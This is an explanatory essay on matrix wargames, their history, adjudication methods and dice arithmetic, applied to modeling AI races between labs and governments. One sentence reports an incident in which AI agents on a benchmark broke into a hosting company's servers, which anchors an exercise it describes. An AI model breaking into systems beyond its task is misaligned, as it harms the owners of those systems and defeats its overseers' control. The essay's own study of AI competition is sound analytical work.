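# Matrix games and argument-based adjudication for modeling AI competition

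## What a matrix game is and what it is compared with

A matrix game is a wargame in which players may propose any action and argue why it should work. An umpire, or the whole group, weighs the arguments and usually rolls dice to decide the outcome. "Wargame" here has the broad meaning John Lawson III gives it in a 2016 journal issue from CSIAC, a US defence information centre: a representation of conflict whose outcome depends on people's decisions. The conflict can be between companies as well as armies.

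Suppose three people play two rival AI companies and the government that regulates them. The player for the smaller company announces that her company will offer the government early access to its next model in return for priority access to scarce computing power. She argues that the government worries about security, has no good way of testing models itself, and distrusts the larger company. The larger company's player objects that his lawyers would challenge the deal in court within a week. The umpire thinks the case is about even and asks for a 4 or better on a six-sided die. The roll is a 5, so the deal goes ahead and is in place when the next turn begins.

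*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes an exercise in this style about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The seven roles include the lab, the investigators, a regulator, rival labs and the next generation of AI agents. In Epstein's worked example, a player puts an action's chance of success at 60 per cent. The rules convert that into a target of 9 on a 20-sided die and add 2 to the roll. The die shows 10, so the total is 12 and the action succeeds. Epstein calls the exercise a test bed and not a professional wargame, because a script supplies the players' moves, but human players at a table follow the same sequence of claim, odds and roll.

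### Three things called a matrix

Game theorists used the phrase first, with a different meaning. In game theory, a matrix game is a table in which each row is a choice open to one player, each column is a choice open to the other, and each cell holds what the two of them get from that pair of choices. If two AI labs can each either race or hold back, the table has four cells, and neither lab can do anything else. A mathematician can solve such a game by working out the choice, or the random mix of choices, that serves each player best. Williams's game-theory primer, *The Compleat Strategyst*, offers "a general method for solving matrix games" of this kind. The wargame has no payoff table and nothing to solve. The difference that matters most for AI competition is that nobody can fill in a payoff matrix without first listing every move, whereas the wargame leaves the list open.

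The wargame's matrix began as a list of words, called cues. *Matrix gaming newsletter* (Hayes, 1999), an early explainer, prints the basic set of 27, which includes standard wargame concepts such as AMBUSH, SUPPLY LINES and WEATHER EFFECT, as well as emotions such as LOVE, SHAME and FEAR. Each turn, a player built an argument from up to five cues. For example, a player could argue that a general force-marches toward the enemy and brings on an open battle because his troops are rested, the enemy is not expecting him, and the men love their country.

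The name "matrix" remained after the word list fell out of use. *Free Engle Matrix Games*, the inventor's own page of rules, uses it to mean the scenario, including the maps, the characters, the central problem, and anything else that tells players what sort of world they are in. Balagan's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games* uses it to mean everything the players jointly hold true about the game world, including the umpire's briefings, their own background knowledge, and every argument that has already succeeded. In a game about AI, this would include who owns which chips, which laws are in force, and, after the turn described above, the early-access deal. The later meaning is more useful because it explains why a successful move matters beyond its immediate effect, since players can cite it as evidence in later arguments.

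Hayes uses "matrix" only for the cues. He also prints a table that grades arguments from very strong down to stupid and matches each grade to a die roll, but he calls it the Argument Success Table. The early material gives no support for a third meaning of "matrix" as a grid on which the umpire scores arguments.

### From a hobby journal to defence analysis

Published accounts of the format's origin disagree by about four years. University XP's *What are matrix games* (2025) says Chris Engle developed matrix games for teaching in 1992, and the Australian Defence Force's wargaming course notes, *Adjudication*, put his work in the early 1990s. The first-hand evidence points to 1988, the year Engle himself gives in *What are Social Matrix Games* (2025). Bob Cordery, who edited the British wargaming journal *The Nugget* around 1990, reports on his blog, Wargaming Miscellany, that the journal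 printed Engle's "Verbal Analysis Wargaming" in May 1988 and a follow-up in July. Engle says he coined the name in the second article, and the passage Cordery reproduces from it uses the term "MATRIX game". Members of the journal's parent group tried the idea at their conference the same year. Engle confirmed the account in a comment on Cordery's post. The later dates may well come from 1992, when Engle published booklets of ready-to-play scenarios and what he now calls the classical version of the rules.

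Engle was an American psychiatric social worker who played wargames, and he wanted a system in which one person could role-play an entire country. According to Hayes, people told him that only a system built on numbers would work. Engle thought numbers missed the point, because he wanted to represent a nation's character: its culture, its beliefs and its perception of itself. He drew on Kant for the framework of words and on Hegel for the idea that argument and counter-argument produce a synthesis. The July 1988 article also allowed institutions to come under attack from their own internal problems, such as over-hunting in a society that lives by hunting. This is unusual in a wargame, and it suits AI competition, where a lab's safety staff may resign or a ministry may be unable to hire engineers without any opponent having caused the problem.

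For the next several years, hobbyists played matrix games. In Britain the format was centred on Wargame Developments, the group that publishes *The Nugget*. The group's handbook still lists "Matrix Game" alongside megagames, committee games and play-by-mail (Wargame Developments, 2019). In 1991 Cordery and Tim Price ran a seven-player Peninsular War game twice at the group's conference and concluded that players stopped needing the cue cards after a couple of turns. In 1993 they and other members ran a revised version of a different Engle game at two public shows. For a Spanish Civil War game in 1994, Cordery required each player to submit two written arguments a turn, one political and one military, and ruled on them in the order they arrived. Price played in a 1995 postal campaign from Bosnia, where he was serving with NATO. Cordery remembers some mainstream designers scorning the idea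 of matrix games.

Matrix games came into professional use partly through the same people. Paddy Griffith, who wrote an encouraging report on the 1988 trial game, used wargames to teach war studies at Sandhurst, the British officer academy. One of his students was Tom Mouat, who tells the story in Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *Wargaming wisdom* (2024). By then Mouat was running the Defence Modelling, Simulation and Wargaming School at the UK's Defence Academy. He has written much of the practical guidance on matrix games that Epstein relies on. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) also took up the format. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) reports that the laboratory "frequently uses Matrix Games" and supported the design of a published construction kit for them. Dstl finds them good for defining a problem, identifying its variables and drawing out expert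 judgement, but the same slides also list complaints about them as analytical tools.

### Who decides what a move achieves

Adjudication means deciding what a proposed action achieves in the game, and wargamers disagreed about how to do it long before Engle. In the 1820s, the Prussian training game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to resolve moves, such as cannon fire against a line of infantry. By the 1870s, as Epstein recounts, many umpires had replaced the tables with their own judgement because the rules were too slow for real operations. Judgement introduced its own biases, and both approaches have been used ever since.

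In *Sandhurst Kriegsspiel*, Mouat explains that free Kriegsspiel has no rules and relies only on the instructor's military experience, while rigid Kriegsspiel has comprehensive and complex rules for instructors who lack that experience. On this view, a rulebook records what other people have learned about war so that a novice can use it. Nobody has been through a race to advanced AI, so there is little experience to record in a rulebook for a game about one.

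The vocabulary now in use comes from a handbook of the US Naval War College, which Epstein sets out along two axes. The first concerns how the adjudicator reaches a result:

- Under rigid adjudication, results follow from rules, data and procedures that somebody fixed before play. Chess is the pure case.
- Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result and the lead adjudicator may modify or overrule it.
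- Under free adjudication, the adjudicator decides from professional judgement and experience.

Suppose a player wants to hire away a rival lab's best research team. In a rigid game, the designer has written a rule that recruitment costs a set amount of money and succeeds on a roll of 5 or 6. In a semi-rigid game, the umpire starts from the same rule but lets a 4 succeed too, because the rival has just announced layoffs. In a free game, the umpire has no rule to start from and judges how likely the attempt is to succeed, given everything that has happened in the game so far.

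The second axis is whether the players are present during adjudication. In closed adjudication, a separate team works out the results without them. In open adjudication, the players are present, and the process is closer to a discussion with a facilitator.

In these terms, the classic matrix game combines free adjudication with an open process. Players hear the reasons for a ruling and can contest them, and the umpire usually sets only the odds and lets dice decide the result, rather than simply announcing what happened. The Australian course notes put matrix games in a separate category, "consensus", because players accept the umpire's probabilities before anyone rolls. That label slightly overstates the players' role, since the umpire still assigns the probabilities in the procedure the notes describe. Matrix games can also use other kinds of adjudication. Dstl has built what it describes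 as essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication, and Epstein's exercise can use any of the three kinds.

Rigid rules also depend on judgement. According to the same Australian notes, the strength numbers printed on a board wargame's counters relieve the adjudicator of some judgement by passing it to the game's designer. Similarly, if recruitment succeeds on a 5 or 6, the designer decided that earlier, with more time to think but without hearing the players' reasons.

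### Rule-bound games and formal race models

In a rule-bound strategy game, the designer writes down the moves and their effects before play starts, and players choose among them. Abecassis (2024) sketches one about AI competition in *Race to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Players run American frontier labs and compete for prestige and income while trying to avoid defeat by foreign adversaries, a takeover by the US government, and loss of control over a rogue AI. Those dangers are a reasonable summary of what people feared in 2024, and players can learn a lot from trading them off against one another, but the designer chose them. The History of Wargaming Project, quoted in *Matrix games*, complains that ordinary wargames come with rulebooks "containing someone else's idea about what things are important". That complaint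 has some merit for a subject this unsettled.

The open format lets players introduce events that a designer would be unlikely to write into the rules. In *Save Gordon!*, an old hobby matrix game about the British in the Sudan in the 1880s, a player on the Mahdist side argued that the failure of an Irish Home Rule Bill in London had brought down the government, and that the new one had ordered a withdrawal. Cordery recalls that the umpire took this seriously. The British players defeated the argument, but they used up their own arguments for the turn and made no progress. Balagan's *Engle Matrix Game* also lets players argue for changes to the rules themselves, with a limit of one level of rule change, presumably to keep procedural arguments from taking over the game.

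Many real games fall somewhere between the two, and some shift toward one over time. Intelligence Rising, an AI-race exercise, began as a free-form scenario in 2018 and became more rigid in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on that exercise.

A formal race model is a mathematical model of an AI race that specifies the actors, their choices and their payoffs. No people play it. Instead, the analyst works out what each actor would do if it pursued its own payoff and expected the others to do the same. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is one example. The simplest such model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides each choose to race or hold back. Each side gets R if both hold back and P if both race. If only one races, it gets T and the other gets S. The game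 is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, because T > R and P > S, so both sides race and get P, although each would have preferred R. Root (2026) builds a more elaborate model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which the United States and China have a series of strategic interactions on the way to AGI.

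Such a model is appealing because every step can be checked. Anyone who accepts the order of the four payoffs must accept the conclusion, so a reader who disagrees can identify which inequality to dispute. The modeller still has to supply that order, and the analysis leaves out any third option the modeller did not include.

People use all three methods to study AI competition because of a combination of three features. There are few main actors, so two governments and a handful of companies can fit around a table, and a model with two players is tractable. The actors' options are poorly known, which favours a format that leaves the list of moves open. And there is no record of how such races end, so the modeller's payoffs, the designer's tables and the umpire's odds all rest on judgement more than they usually would in, for example, a game about tank battles.

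RAND, the US research institute that published both of these models, also runs role-playing exercises on the same subject. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants advised the US government on its response to a rival's progress toward AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who believed it would give a decisive advantage to whoever got there first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. Participants disagreed about the size of that first-mover advantage, whereas in a formal model the modeller sets it once for everyone as part of the payoffs.

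Bringing people together to play does not make up for the missing evidence, though. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the usual ways of adjudicating wargames fail on this sort of problem, where experience and data are scarce and the aim is to explore rather than teach. His examples were information warfare and regional nuclear conflict. One of the two main causes he identifies is the belief that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when in practice they are the dominant players. In a matrix game about AI, the person who decides that a treaty has a one-in-three chance of holding shapes the outcome as much as whoever plays China.

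## How players propose and argue for a move

An adjudicator in a matrix game can rule only on what somebody proposes, so the outcome depends heavily on how players argue and who gets to object. Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, gives the fullest account of the procedure, which he compares to a court of law. One player makes a case, the others answer it, somebody rules, and play moves to the next person. Every role makes one argument per turn. Mouat allows at most half an hour for each turn and wants at least six turns, which is enough for two rounds of action, reaction and counter-action, so that players face the consequences of their earlier actions.

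### Roles and objectives

Mouat uses "actor" to mean a role in the game, such as a state, a company or a protest movement. One or more players speak for each actor, which gets a brief of at most one page written from its point of view. For a North Korean player, Mouat copies text from North Korea's website. The designer of an AI game could do the same with a lab's published safety policy and its chief executive's essays, though a player who has read only those may run the lab more scrupulously than its real managers would.

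In serious games, Mouat has players write their own objectives, partly to check that they have read the brief. At least one objective must be for four or five years ahead. He tests the wording by adding an exclamation mark, which works for "Stay in Power!" but not for a sentence about ensuring the continuity of the electoral process.

The players' objectives also have to conflict. In *Kazhdyy Gorod*, a beginners' game about unrest in an invented post-Soviet city, the mayor wants to end the protests and keep his job. The protest leader wants to force an election without being the first to use violence. The police chief is nominally on the mayor's side, but he wants to crush the protests in a way that makes him look good, and the mayor could easily lose his job as a result. *Matrix games* calls these interlocking interests the heart of the game, and creating them is most of the design work.

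### An argument from start to finish

An invented AI game has six actors: a government that trails in AI, the home government of the leading lab, a rival power, a rival lab, a bloc of smaller states, and a network of AI safety researchers. Nobody plays the leading lab. Each turn covers three months. In the brief, the lab has built one of its largest data centres in the trailing country, where electricity is cheap, and has publicly promised to accept outside inspection.

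The trailing government's player proposes an action: her government offers to host an international inspection body at the data centre, in return for access to the lab's newest model. She adds a result that everyone can check. By the end of the turn, inspectors are on site and her government's scientists are using the model. She gives three reasons why the lab would agree:

- The lab has promised to accept inspection, and no other government has offered to pay for it.
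- The data centre needs this government's approval for more electricity.
- Last turn, the smaller states' player successfully argued that those states would buy AI services only from labs that accept inspection, so the deal opens a market.

The home government's player objects that the lab's security staff would block the deal. A country that is behind has the most to gain from copying the model, and inspectors inside the building could help it do so.

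The rival lab's player then says that every other government will demand the same terms. This may well be true, but it is no reason for the offer to fail. Mouat advises facilitators, who run the session and often adjudicate, to watch for objections about what happens afterwards, because a player who raises one has already accepted that the move works. The facilitator sets the point aside until the end of the turn. That leaves three reasons for the move and one against, which the adjudicator turns into odds. If nobody had objected, Mouat would let the move succeed without a roll.

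Both guides limit what players may use as a reason, and they separate established facts, which come from the briefs or from earlier successful arguments, from reasonable assumptions about how the world works. *Kazhdyy Gorod* lets players cite reasonable assumptions freely, while Mouat's later guide requires a successful argument first. This looks like a mistake in the later guide, because both texts give the same example. Nobody has to argue that the police have training and equipment, but a player who wants unarmed protesters to beat the police must first win an argument that gives the protesters weapons, numbers or unusual devotion.

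By the same rule, players in the inspection game can assume that the lab has competent security staff. If the trailing government wants its spies to copy the model unnoticed, its player must first establish that they have the skill. But it is harder to decide what counts as common sense about AI than about riot police. For example, informed people disagree about how much a given model would speed up research, and players don't have to defend a claim against objections if the adjudicator accepts it as common sense.

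### How a move becomes a fact

If the roll succeeds, the inspectors are in the building and stay there until another argument removes them. Engle and Hale-Evans describe the roll as the point when an action becomes a fact in the game world. Next turn, the home government's player cannot argue that the inspectors never arrived. He could argue that a new export order forces them out, though Mouat discourages straight reversals because they make a poor story. The safety researchers' player can cite the inspectors as a reason why a hidden fault in the model is discovered.

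A failed roll can also establish a fact, since the objection explains why the move failed. Here, the lab's security staff blocked the deal because they feared theft, and other players can now use that distrust in their own arguments.

At the end of the turn, the facilitator reviews the new facts and continues any unfinished processes. The players suggest side effects and agree on the most likely ones, and the rival lab's point about other governments comes up again here. Mouat sometimes assigns an expert to argue for unintended consequences. He also suggests a "press" player, who records what happened and puts a public spin on it. Otherwise, a flip chart and a few counters on the map are usually enough.

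### Three ways to set out an argument

In the oldest protocol, a player states an action, its result and the reasons for it. Engle's free rules, as given by *History of Wargaming Project*, require three reasons, and opponents respond by saying what happens instead. In the version that Engle describes, each player then rolls for their own argument, those who fail drop out, and the outcome proposed in the last remaining argument happens. Under these rules, the home government's player might respond to the inspection deal by arguing that the lab moves its newest model to a data centre at home, rather than only objecting to the deal. The roll then decides between two events, so the story moves on even if the original proposal is defeated.

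In the pros and cons protocol, which Mouat recommends, opponents give reasons why the action might fail, and the adjudicator weighs them against the reasons for. *Kazhdyy Gorod* works through a case. The police chief wants to disperse protesters in an old industrial zone and gives four reasons, all of which the facilitator accepts:

- His officers are experienced and do not fear unarmed protesters.
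- They have light armoured vehicles to get there quickly.
- They are freer to use force than Western police.
- The zone gives the crowd little room to hide and plenty of room to scatter.

The other players reply that walled factories would keep the police vehicles out, and that the zone is full of pipes and lumps of concrete that the protesters could use as weapons. The facilitator counts these together as one objection, because the protesters are probably outside the factories, and the police will have achieved their aim if the protesters run away. Concrete is also no more common there than anywhere else, and the police are in armoured vehicles. Mouat likes this protocol partly because it copes with very knowledgeable players, and because players already have an explanation when a roll fails.

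Balagan proposed a stricter form after watching two players in the game *Missing General*. They often said what their troops did without saying why, and the reasons they gave were not always based on the briefing or on earlier arguments. His form has three headings: the change to the matrix (the shared picture of the game world), the specific benefit the player wants, and the support the matrix gives. Under this form, a German player who had only placed outposts on three roads would also have to say that he wanted early warning of an attack, that his troops were experienced, and that placing outposts was standard procedure.

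Balagan's stricter form does not guarantee the benefit a player hopes for. Under action and result, one successful roll for the inspection deal puts inspectors in the data centre and gives the government access to the model. Under the stricter form, the roll only opens the inspection body, and the government may need another argument to get the access to the model that it wants. This seems better for AI agreements, because signing a deal doesn't guarantee getting what it promised.

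### Turn order, secrets and deals

Players in matrix games mostly take turns. Mouat fixes the order so that opponents alternate, and lets allies swap places if they ask. When an early move makes a later player's plan pointless, he calls it bad luck and, if necessary, deals numbered cards to shuffle the order from that turn on. In a game about a race, that may be too late. If two labs both plan to release a model this turn, whoever speaks first releases first, so the fixed order decides the question the game was meant to explore.

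Written moves come closer to simultaneous play. In Balagan's *Engle Matrix Game as a Wargaming Campaign*, players write their arguments before announcing them, and directly conflicting results cancel out. If two generals each argue that they attack and win, the battle happens, but they fight it under separate rules to decide the winner. By the same rule, two labs that both claim to release first would both release, but neither would get the benefit of being first. Cordery rules on written moves in the order they arrive, which Wargaming Miscellany's *28 years later* (2016) calls "first come, first adjudicated". This rewards whoever writes fastest.

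A player making a secret move writes it down, hands it to the facilitator, and tells the other players only that it exists. In *Kazhdyy Gorod* the player rolls the dice at once. Mouat now prefers to wait until events reveal the secret, for instance when a spy steals the fake blueprints. He bases this on the false email server that Emmanuel Macron's campaign set up for hackers to find in 2017. In the inspection game, the home government's player could write that its engineers have helped the lab give the inspectors a weakened copy of the model. The adjudicator would rule on this move when the scientists first test the copy.

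Both guides limit secret moves. Mouat restricts them to specific acts of misdirection, and *Kazhdyy Gorod* suggests a limit of one per player per game. Too many secret moves slow the game down, and other players can't object to a move they can't see, so the facilitator must judge it alone. These limits are awkward for a game about AI competition, in which players may reasonably want to hide training runs, thefts and test results all at once. However, Mouat lets a team write a plan of up to three arguments in advance and keep it from opponents. A planned argument is much more likely to succeed, but the team loses the plan if it needs the resources for something else first.

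Deals between players need no argument. Mouat calls it a common error to argue that another player's actor agrees to something, because that player is in the room and can answer. The inspection offer was open to argument only because nobody played the leading lab. If someone had, the government's player would have had to persuade that person privately between turns. The lab's player might have asked for something the government had not thought of, such as cheaper electricity. For analytical games, Mouat wants a record of these talks, including the private and public reasons any failed. Public announcements do not use up a turn either, unless the player claims a measurable effect.

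### What counts as too large a move

Each actor gets one action a turn. The action can be as big as the general mobilisation of a militia, which Mouat accepts as a single action. Mobilising the militia and ordering a missile strike are two actions, and choosing between them shows what the player thinks matters most. The actor's other activities continue as usual during the turn. The inspection offer counts as one action because its two halves are a single exchange. A player who also wanted to start a national chip programme would have to wait a turn to do so.

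Some projects need several successes. To reopen an abandoned factory in *Kazhdyy Gorod*, the mayor has to find the money, get the machinery working and recruit trained workers, each with a separate argument. Both guides set a maximum of three successes, because a longer project would dominate the game. This limit reflects the length of a session more than the scale of a project, so a chip factory and a modest training programme could take the same number of turns.

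The time a turn represents also affects what a successful argument can achieve. When a turn lasts a week, a successful request for reinforcements may produce only a message that they are on their way. Players can still start projects that will not finish before the game ends. In a game about the Baltic with week-long turns, Mouat would allow an argument for an electricity cable from Sweden to Lithuania and assume that it eventually gets built unless somebody stops it.

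### Where the arguing goes wrong

The most obvious weakness is that matrix games favor good talkers. Dstl warns that the games can be hostile places, where peers judge a player's ideas in public and confident speakers do best. The most senior or most expert person can crowd out everyone else. *Facilitating Professional Wargames* (Jago, 2025) describes how discussion follows the highest-ranking person's opinion, making it harder for others to disagree. *A Practical Guide for Women in Wargaming* adds that many women report being talked over or ignored, and that unexplained jargon shuts people out. Jargon is a particular problem for AI games, since they may bring together machine-learning engineers and diplomats who may not understand each other's terms.

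Facilitators have several remedies. Mouat cuts off people who interrupt and tells them they have had their turn. If the table votes on an argument by show of hands, he has the most senior people vote last. The women's guide recommends setting a speaking order and inviting quieter participants to contribute. Jago invites them in by asking specific questions, taking care not to pick on anyone. *Your boss players and sponsor* (2012) says a game director needs the moral courage to resist improper interference from senior people, and enough expertise to recognise when the interference is justified.

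Jago also insists that a facilitator should have no opinions, and that facilitating and umpiring are very different jobs. In a small matrix game, one person often does both. That person encourages a nervous player to raise an objection, then has to rule that it is worthless. Giving the jobs to two people would help.

A matrix game can cover almost anything in theory, but in practice it covers the topics its players are expert in, a problem Dstl calls skewed representation. Security officials would probably fill the inspection game with espionage and export controls and hardly touch the research itself. Players who know too little freeze or argue badly, according to University XP, which recommends giving them reading material beforehand and a starting list of possible actions.

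Mouat adds political, economic and social counters to the map, because if all the counters are military, most of the arguments will be too. He also lays out cue cards about things players might overlook. In the inspection game, one card could be about the lab's senior researchers thinking of leaving. With inexperienced groups, he even breaks the one-action rule and requires a second argument on a non-military subject. These measures are sensible, but they are limited to what the designer knows. Dstl also worries that players and adjudicators "don't know what they don't know", which is harder to fix when the subject is a technology nobody has seen yet.

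Dstl objects that giving every actor one move a turn underplays some actors and inflates others. Mouat's example is a Baltic game in which a sponsor wants to include every state in the region, which would give Russia one action to the other states' seven. He would rather merge the Baltic states into one actor and the Nordic states into another, and add Russian dissidents. He could also give stronger actors extra arguments, but that slows the game. Another method, which he credits to Sue Collins of NATO, starts with only the two main opponents making moves. Everyone else votes on the arguments until events become important enough for them to step in. Mouat says this worked far better than he expected.

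Mouat defends balance because a hopelessly one-sided situation would not be a crisis. That holds for a border dispute, but an AI race may be interesting because one side is far ahead. If a game supposes that one lab's models have greatly sped up its own research, equal turns hide the advantage that the players came to examine. Letting that lab make extra arguments would be worth the delay to the game. Mouat also describes having two players with conflicting briefs share an actor, which can move only when they agree. This suits companies well, since a lab would lose its turn if its commercial and safety chiefs could not agree.

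The last fault is counting reasons instead of weighing them. Players learn that more reasons mean better odds, so they produce what Mouat calls a laundry list, or repeat an accepted reason in different words. The designer who writes the blog Bastionland found that requiring three reasons felt like box-ticking. He replaced the requirement with "leverage", which is whatever makes the action likely to succeed and can be a single compelling reason. Mouat keeps the lists but lets one compelling reason count as two, and two or three weak ones count as one.

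On a simple count, the government leads three to one on the inspection offer. But the one objection is that a competitor's inspectors would get near the lab's most valuable property, and a real lab might refuse for that reason alone, no matter what it had promised or how much it wanted the electricity. Counting the objection double only narrows the score to three to two, so an adjudicator who thinks it decisive has to abandon the count and explain why to a player who gave three good reasons.

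## How an argument becomes odds and a dice roll

After the argument over the inspection deal, the facilitator has three reasons in favour and one against, and has to turn them into a chance of success. Wargamers have several methods for this, which can give very different odds for the same move.

The quickest method is for the referee to judge the argument as a whole. In Balagan's version of the Engle game, the referee grades the argument's logical strength and the player rolls one six-sided die. A very strong argument succeeds on 2 or more, a strong one on 3, a normal one on 4, a weak one on 5, and a very weak one only on a 6. Irrefutable arguments always succeed and stupid ones never do. Each step up in grade adds one winning face of the die, or about 17 percentage points. A referee who found the case for inspection strong would give it a 67 per cent chance. But players can't see how the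 referee got from three reasons and an objection to "strong", so they have little to contest.

### Adding up reasons on two dice

In the method Mouat calls weighted probabilities, the player rolls two six-sided dice and needs a total of 7 or more. Each strong reason for the move adds 1 to the roll, and each strong reason against it subtracts 1. Two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, so anyone can work out the odds by counting the ways that succeed.

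| Net modifier | Total needed on the dice | Ways to succeed, out of 36 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 or more | 10 | 28% |
| −1 | 8 or more | 15 | 42% |
| 0 | 7 or more | 21 | 58% |
| +1 | 6 or more | 26 | 72% |
| +2 | 5 or more | 30 | 83% |

The inspection deal has a net modifier of +2, so it succeeds 83 per cent of the time. If the facilitator counts the security objection double, the modifier drops to +1 and the chance of success falls to 72 per cent.

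An extra reason raises the chance of success most near the middle of the table. Each +1 makes one more total count as a success, and totals near 7 are the most common. Going from −1 to 0 makes a 7 succeed, which the dice can produce in six ways, and adds 17 percentage points. Going from +1 to +2 makes a 5 succeed, which they can produce in four ways, and adds 11. At +4 the chance is already 97 per cent, so a player who adds weak reasons to a strong case gains almost nothing.

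The same arithmetic applies to favours saved from earlier turns. Mouat lets a player who has won public support keep a counter and spend it later for +1 on a roll. In the inspection game, that counter would add 14 percentage points to an evenly balanced argument's chance of success, but only 8 to that of the deal as it stands.

With no reasons on either side, a move succeeds 58 per cent of the time. Mouat calls this a "narrative bias", because it helps the story move on. Groups that dislike it can roll dice of two colours and count only half of the ways to make 7 as successes, which lowers the chance to exactly 50 per cent. The bias is harmless in a hobby game, but in a game about AI it favours players who propose changes over those who want to keep things as they are. If most treaties in a session succeed, this bias may be part of the reason.

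### Starting from the player's own estimate

Epstein's rulebook turns the odds that a player claims into a difficulty, the number to reach on a 20-sided die:

difficulty = round((100 − stated per cent) / 5) + 1

Each face of the die is worth 5 per cent, so the formula gives players the chance they asked for. A player who states 60 per cent gets a difficulty of 9, and 12 of the 20 faces show 9 or more. A modifier then applies, equal to the number of reasons for the move minus the number against, capped at 3 in either direction. Any modifier for resources is added to this.

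Suppose the trailing government's player puts the inspection deal at 60 per cent and has no resource modifier. Her three reasons and the one objection add 2 to the roll, so she needs a 7 or more on the die. Fourteen of the twenty faces meet that, a 70 per cent chance. Each reason here adds 5 percentage points, however strong the case already is, until the odds reach the limits of the die. A natural 1 (a roll of 1 before any modifier) always fails, so no move can have more than a 95 per cent chance.

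This rule has two problems when competitive people play. It counts the same reasons twice, because the player presumably said 60 per cent with her three reasons in mind and then gets a bonus for them. Across Epstein's 378 test actions, the average stated chance was 58.5 per cent, and applying the rulebook raised it to 74.3. The rule also rewards exaggeration, since a claim of 80 per cent would have given her a difficulty of 5 and a final chance of 90 per cent. Human players, unlike scripted ones, have a reason to exaggerate, so the rule needs an adjudicator who can challenge the opening claim.

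### Asking everyone at once

Mouat used weighted probabilities for years but now recommends estimative probability for high-level policy and analytical games. After the arguments, everyone present estimates the move's chance of success without discussion, and they all reveal their estimates at the same time. The facilitator takes a middle value, and the player rolls percentage dice, which give a number from 1 to 100. The move succeeds if the roll is at or below the facilitator's value.

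Mouat's reasons come from research on the wisdom of crowds. A group can estimate better than its members if they know different things, judge independently, and have some way of combining their views. Showing cards simultaneously helps keep the judgments independent, since nobody can wait to see what the most senior person thinks. But it doesn't ensure that the players know different things, and ten people who follow the same AI commentators may agree closely and all be wrong for the same reason.

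The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1* (2017) is a set of cards for this purpose, marked 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent, each with a verbal label. For example, 30 per cent is "probably not" and 70 per cent is "very likely". The label for 50 per cent is "probable", which many people would take to mean better than even, so players should go by the number. According to Professional Wargaming's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of slides by Mouat, English has no adjective that most people understand as a 30 per cent chance.

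For the inspection deal, suppose five people write down their own figures instead of using cards, and they give 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 per cent. The median (the middle value) is 50, so the deal has an even chance. The mean is 54 because the 90 pulls it up. If that person had said 60, the mean would have dropped to 48 but the median would still be 50. This is why Mouat, in a later edition of his guide that Epstein cites, prefers the median for groups of fewer than about twenty. In the earlier edition he also accepted the mode, the most common answer, because it is quick to find, but there is no mode here because all five answers differ.

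The later edition also tells facilitators to record the spread of answers. A group that said 45, 50, 50, 50 and 55 would give the player the same dice roll, but its members would agree that the deal was a toss-up. In the group above, one person thinks the lab will almost certainly sign and another thinks it probably won't. Mouat has the facilitator discuss extreme answers briefly, which is worthwhile here because the disagreement about how a lab makes decisions may be the most useful thing the turn produces. The person who said 90 may believe that the lab needs the electricity, while the person who said 30 may believe that its security staff have a veto.

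Groups that state odds as a difficulty and a modifier have to convert each pair into a chance of success before comparing or combining judgments. In an example from Epstein, four AI judges ruling on one action set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12, with modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6. These give chances of 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent, so the judges disagreed less than their difficulties alone suggest. Epstein takes the median chance, 65 per cent. Taking the median difficulty and median modifier separately would combine two numbers that no judge had paired.

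The same arguments give the inspection deal an 83 per cent chance on two dice, 70 per cent on the 20-sided die and 50 per cent by estimative probability. The two-dice rule starts at 58 per cent and adds 25 points for the extra reasons, while the 20-sided rule starts at the player's 60 per cent and adds 10. Under estimative probability, the five voters could weigh the objection as heavily as they liked, and some clearly thought it mattered more than the three reasons together. That freedom makes estimative probability the best of the three for AI competition, where one objection is often decisive.

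This method depends on honest voters. Mouat warns that competitive players vote for themselves, and he suggests barring players from voting on their own arguments and watching how their direct rivals vote. In a six-player game, these measures could remove two of the six votes, so letting observers vote helps, as Mouat recommends in any case.

Mouat also likes to roll two six-sided dice after a card vote, because non-gamers find them easier to follow. He requires a total of at least 4 for a 90 per cent chance of success, 6 for 70, 7 for 50, 9 for 30 and 11 for 10. The dice give roughly these odds, except that a 50 per cent chance again becomes 58 per cent unless the group counts only some 7s as successes.

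### Competing arguments and longer plans

Under Engle's oldest rule, players roll for two rival outcomes until one fails. Suppose the inspection deal has a 70 per cent chance of passing each roll, and the home government's counter-argument, that the lab moves its newest model to a data centre at home, has a 50 per cent chance. In each round, there is a 35 per cent chance that only the deal passes and a 15 per cent chance that only the counter-argument passes. There is also a 35 per cent chance that both pass, and then the players roll again.

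That leaves a 15 per cent chance that both fail, and the players need to agree beforehand what that means because the rule affects the odds. If they roll again, the deal wins 70 per cent of contests. If a double failure means that neither event happens, the deal wins only 54 per cent, the counter-argument wins 23 per cent, and nothing changes in the remaining 23 per cent.

Engle's current short rules are simpler. Any player can demand a roll of two dice, and on 7 or more the event happens. On 6 or less, it fails and can never happen in that game. This keeps a story from repeating itself, but it is a poor fit for an AI race, where a lab that fails to train a model this quarter will probably try again next quarter.

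Plans with several steps are riskier than they seem. If a project needs three successes and each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Each step would need about an 89 per cent chance to give the whole plan a 70 per cent chance. The number of steps the designer chooses therefore matters as much as the odds of each one. The inspection deal, for example, has a 70 per cent chance as one action, but only a 49 per cent chance if the facilitator rules that opening the inspection body and getting access to the model are separate steps at 70 per cent each.

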